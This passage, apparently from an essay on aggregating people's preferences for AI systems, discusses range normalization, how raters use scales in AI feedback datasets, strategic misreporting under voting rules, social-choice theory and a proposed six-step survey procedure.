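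*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a 2025 essay, shows how badly this can go. It discusses a proposal in which a delegate for each human negotiates over what an AI should do, expecting that one randomly chosen vote will settle any disagreement. Someone who wants everyone else to suffer then has a bargaining advantage, because the others will concede a lot to avoid the chance that his vote decides, and they will concede more the more harm he wants.

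### How people rate AI answers

Most evidence on how people use rating scales comes from questions about their own lives. Ratings of AI answers are a useful second source, because some researchers already use these ratings to train models.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recorded 1,500 people from 75 countries talking with language models on topics they chose, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on the dataset, participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect," and the software hid the underlying score from 1 to 100 so that the numbers wouldn't influence them. Hiding the numbers may also discourage people from rounding to 50 or 100. But "Perfect" could still mean either the best answer any AI might write or the best that current models can manage.

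The design also makes it hard to compare participants. In the first round, they rated answers from up to four models. For the rest of the conversation, the software kept only the model each participant had rated highest, and participants rated two of its answers at each turn. Participants therefore rated different answers to different questions, and their own earlier ratings affected which answers they saw. If Kenyans gave higher ratings than Germans, they might be more generous raters, or they might have asked questions that the models answered better.

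In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, three experts rated the same AI answers about mental health from 1 to 5. The most lenient averaged 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. On whether the AI kept to proper boundaries and gave suitable disclaimers, the gap was 1.69 points, more than a third of the scale. The strictest expert gave 332 of 360 answers a 2 on this question, while the most lenient spread their ratings over 3, 4 and 5.

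Training on the average of such ratings assumes that the experts differ only by random noise, but they differed in a consistent direction. Correcting for scale use would be a mistake if the strict expert really thought the answers were worse. The study found signs of this, since that expert also saw more potential for harm in them. Stretching everyone's ratings to the same spread would also be risky. When someone rates 92% of answers a 2, the few exceptions account for all of their spread, so those ratings would gain far more weight.

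Some researchers want to replace rating scales with amounts of money. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to replace one AI answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a rival improves the style of two other answers, each improvement worth 0.2. The rival wins two of the three comparisons, although its improvements are worth far less. Stating an amount took the labelers only 6% to 10% longer than choosing an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, which suggests that the amounts aren't just noise.

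A dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so Whitfill and Slocum make labelers' dollar amounts comparable by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This is acceptable because they are estimating what one developer wants from a model. If a city did the same with its residents, it would be assuming that everyone cares equally about the answers on average, which is a moral choice, as is setting everyone's best to 1.

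The choice of rescaling method matters most when a system favors whoever is worst off. *MPO* (2025) combines reward models, each predicting how much a particular group will like an answer. If one group's model produces lower numbers throughout, that group always appears worst off, so the system always favors it.

### Gaining weight by misreporting

People gain nothing by lying to Gallup about their best possible life, but in a normalized vote they can gain influence by claiming a narrower range. Ana prefers policy Y. Even if she sincerely believes that her best outcome is at 100, she can make Y win by claiming that it is at 40. Ben can then claim that his best is at 60, which raises his loss from 0.2 to 0.33 and makes X win again. If both keep narrowing their ranges, Ana will put her worst at 10 and her best at 20, and Ben will put his at 40 and 60. Each policy then scores 1, and the vote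 only counts how many people prefer each policy.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, people can instead gain by overstating their best outcome. Suppose Ben's fallback is 30. If Ana gives her best as 40, the smallest proportional gain is 0.25 under X and 0.14 under Y, so X wins. If she gives it as 100, her own gains fall to 0.10 under X and 0.20 under Y. The smallest gain is then 0.10 under X and 0.14 under Y, so Y wins, which is better for her. Designers of such a system can therefore predict which way people will lie and check whether the reported endpoints lean that way.

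*Overstating* shows mathematically that strategic voters who can express how strongly they feel will exaggerate in large elections with several candidates, but not necessarily in small ones. Laboratory experiments suggest that people exaggerate when they can see how. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had groups divide a budget among projects by averaging everyone's proposals. Participants proposed extreme divisions when the best strategy was easy to identify. A rule based on medians should in theory make honest proposals a good strategy more often, but its results in the experiment were mixed.

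*(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2009) reports on experimental elections in which participants ranked the options and the Borda count decided. Surprisingly few people voted strategically, even when they knew the others' preferences, but significantly more did once they also knew how the others had actually voted. This is encouraging for a city that asks its residents in private. But if residents have AI assistants answer for them, the assistants could find the best strategy in seconds, and the experiments would be a poor guide because they tested people working things out for themselves.

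Advocates of range voting don't think exaggeration is so bad. *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?* points out that with three candidates, every system based on rankings sometimes rewards voters for putting a candidate above one they like better, while range voting doesn't. And if everyone gave only top and bottom scores, the result would be approval voting, in which people mark the candidates they find acceptable. This defense is fair for choosing a president but weaker for an AI system whose designers adopted normalized scores to learn how much people care, since that is the first information exaggeration destroys.

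Even honest voters' grades can depend on the scale. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment during the 2012 French presidential election in which people at polling places graded the candidates on one of four scales (0 or 1; −1, 0 or 1; 0, 1 or 2; and 0 to 20). Multiplying the grades from one scale did not reproduce those from another, although voters' rankings of the candidates were not inconsistent. Negative grades had a symbolic force that affected some candidates more than others. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment designed to separate the effect of negative grades from that of a longer scale. An AI system that labeled the worst outcome −1 instead of 0 might therefore get different answers, even though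 the two labels are mathematically equivalent.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences in language model training reward strategic answers. Under one of them, a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, reduce the total benefit to almost nothing. This mathematical result gives little evidence of how often labelers would answer strategically.

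### Equal say and unequal stakes

Even if everyone interpreted the endpoints the same way and answered truthfully, people could still dispute whether equal ranges are fair. The best-known argument for equal ranges is in Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no reasonable rule can combine people's rankings if the choice between two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens replied that this condition must be dropped, because the only evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another is how they compare both with other options. They weakened Arrow's conditions and showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the weaker conditions.

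Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example by Pearce to show what the further options add. Five children are in a kindergarten. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the ranges cover only these two options, x wins by 4 to 1. If they also cover possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies, one toy is only about a thousandth of the range for each of the four, while the illness still takes up nearly all of the fifth child's range, so y wins by almost 5 to 4.

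Peitler and Schlag prove that each version follows from its own relaxation of Arrow's conditions, so their proofs don't settle which one to use. The example is a strong reason to prefer the wider version, which also answers part of the complaint that equal ranges ignore how much people have at stake. Under that version, people get a lot of weight in a decision when they have a lot at stake in it compared with the rest of what could happen to them.

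The harder case is when one person's whole range is wider than another's. The philosopher Daniel Hausman discussed this case in 1995. According to *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 2026 summary of his article that Hausman has said he thinks is accurate, he was arguing against the theory that a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer. Weintraub's critical note on the article, also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, divides his argument into three steps. First, the only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied is the zero-one rule, another name for range normalization. Second, that rule is unfair. Third, a theory of well-being that can't support fair comparisons must be wrong, so well-being isn't the satisfaction of preferences.

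Weintraub contests Hausman's first step because she thinks his arguments fail to show that the zero-one rule is the only option. She also thinks that his third step, if correct, would refute other plausible theories of well-being. Neither objection shows that the rule is fair. If Hausman is right, the rule is a bad measure of who benefits most, and if Weintraub is right, there may be better measures.

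A defender of equal ranges can accept all of this and say that the rule shares out influence, as elections do, without measuring anyone's benefit. Karni and Weymark derive the rule from a principle of impartiality. The principle covers cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. The argument depends on how we measure strength. If we measure it against each person's own best and worst, equal ranges follow quite naturally. But someone who thinks that Ben has more at stake in life than Ana will deny that their preferences were equally strong.

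Equal ranges also mean the system doesn't have to judge who has more at stake. If it weighted people by their stakes, it would need an estimate for each person, and mistakes or prejudice in those estimates would silently reduce the influence of whole groups. Even people who think unequal weights are right in principle have reason to be cautious, because those who run the system would have an interest in what the estimates were.

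Equal ranges also disadvantage some people. A powerful AI system could do far worse things to people than any city policy. Suppose Ben dreads one of them so much that it lies 900 points below his old worst outcome, and Ana has no such fear. His range is now 1,000 points wide, so the 20 points he loses under policy Y count for 0.02. Ana's 10 points count for at least 0.1, so Y wins whichever endpoint she chooses. Ben loses nearly all his influence over the housing office because of an unrelated fear. A designer could prevent this by ruling out such outcomes for everyone beforehand and letting the ranges cover only the outcomes that remain.

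Dividing by another measure of spread instead of the range can be worse. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that divides each person's values by their standard deviation and adds them up, the same scaling that Whitfill and Slocum use for their labelers. Bob cares about one outcome and regards all others as equally worthless. With a million possible outcomes, his favorite is 1,000 units above the rest, while someone whose values are evenly spread has about 3.5 units between worst and best. Bob's preference outweighs those of about 290 such people, and adding more outcomes increases his influence. Under range normalization, his favorite outcome would count for 1, like anyone else's.

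Equal ranges therefore seem a reasonable way to share influence over ordinary policies that leave nobody badly harmed, but a poor way to decide who should get a scarce medicine. On either view, Ana shouldn't gain or lose influence because she took "best" to mean "best I can expect," since how she read the word doesn't change what she has at stake.

### A procedure for asking

The survey evidence suggests six steps for a city or company that wants to collect best and worst outcomes:

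1. Fix the endpoint scope in the question. "The best and worst of these outcomes for you, over the next five years" leaves less to interpret than "your best possible outcome."
2. Show everyone the same list of outcomes, including very good and very bad ones, before they rate any of them. Each person picks their own best and worst from the list and places the others in between.
3. After the ratings, ask people what they had in mind at each end, including whether they were thinking of anything that wasn't on the list.
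4. Add at least three calibration items, such as short descriptions of fictional residents whom a policy affects, and have people rate how good the result is for each character.
5. Use the calibration items to correct the averages of large groups, because individual corrections are too noisy.
6. Rerun the choice under other readings of the endpoints and publish all the results.

The first three steps rest on evidence that people interpret endpoints differently and that the list of outcomes changes the ratings. That evidence comes from questions about life satisfaction, salaries and exam scores, so applying it to AI policies is an inference. The second step also lets whoever writes the list influence the results. If the list leaves out the outcome Ana dreads most, her range shrinks and her other preferences gain weight. Residents should be able to propose outcomes before the list is final,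 and two random halves of the sample can rate slightly different lists to show how much the choice of items matters.

The fourth and fifth steps extend methods for comparing the well-being of groups, and their use in choosing policies for AI is untested. Suppose people in Ana's district spread their ratings of the fictional residents 1.5 times as widely as people elsewhere do. Dividing the district's average gain from policy Y by 1.5 lowers it from 0.25 to 0.17, which is less than Ben's loss of 0.2, so X wins. But the calibration items can't show why the district spreads its ratings more widely. If its people misread the scope, the correction restores what they meant. If the worst and best outcomes open to them are closer together, the correction stops treating everyone's range as equal and compares stakes instead, which a defender of equal say would reject. Only the answers to the third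 step can distinguish these two cases, and those answers are partly people's guesses about their own thinking.

A group correction also assumes that Ana uses the scale the way others in her group do. A city would need a good reason to lower someone's influence because of how people of the same age or schooling use a scale, and some groupings, such as ethnicity, may be unacceptable whatever the statistics show. People who rate fictional characters in a happiness survey also have nothing to gain by skewing their ratings, but residents who know that these ratings determine their weight can skew them too.

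The sixth step requires only arithmetic. Suppose 500 residents are like Ana and 500 are like Ben. Of those like Ana, 40% took 40 as their best and the other 60% took 100.

| Reading of Ana's best outcome | Total gain from choosing Y | Total loss from choosing Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people answered | 80 | 100 | X |
| Everyone takes 100 | 50 | 100 | X |
| Everyone takes 40 | 125 | 100 | Y |

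Y wins only if more than two-thirds of the Anas read the endpoint narrowly. If the question clearly asked for the best that anyone could have, the narrow readings are mistakes and the city can choose X with some confidence. If the wording was ambiguous, the vote hasn't settled the matter. The city could look for a third policy that is acceptable under every reading, or leave the decision to elected officials who have to defend it. The table can also include rows for uneven steps, since Ben's 20 points may be worth more or less than twice Ana's 10.

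A pilot could compare the six-step procedure with a plain rating scale. Half the participants would rate policies for an AI system from 0 to 100, and the other half would follow the six steps. A few weeks later, both groups would repeat the task with the items in a different order. If the procedure works, the chosen policy should change less often in the group that followed the six steps. Telling a random subset of each group that their answers will decide a real policy would show how much people misstate their endpoints when their answers have consequences.
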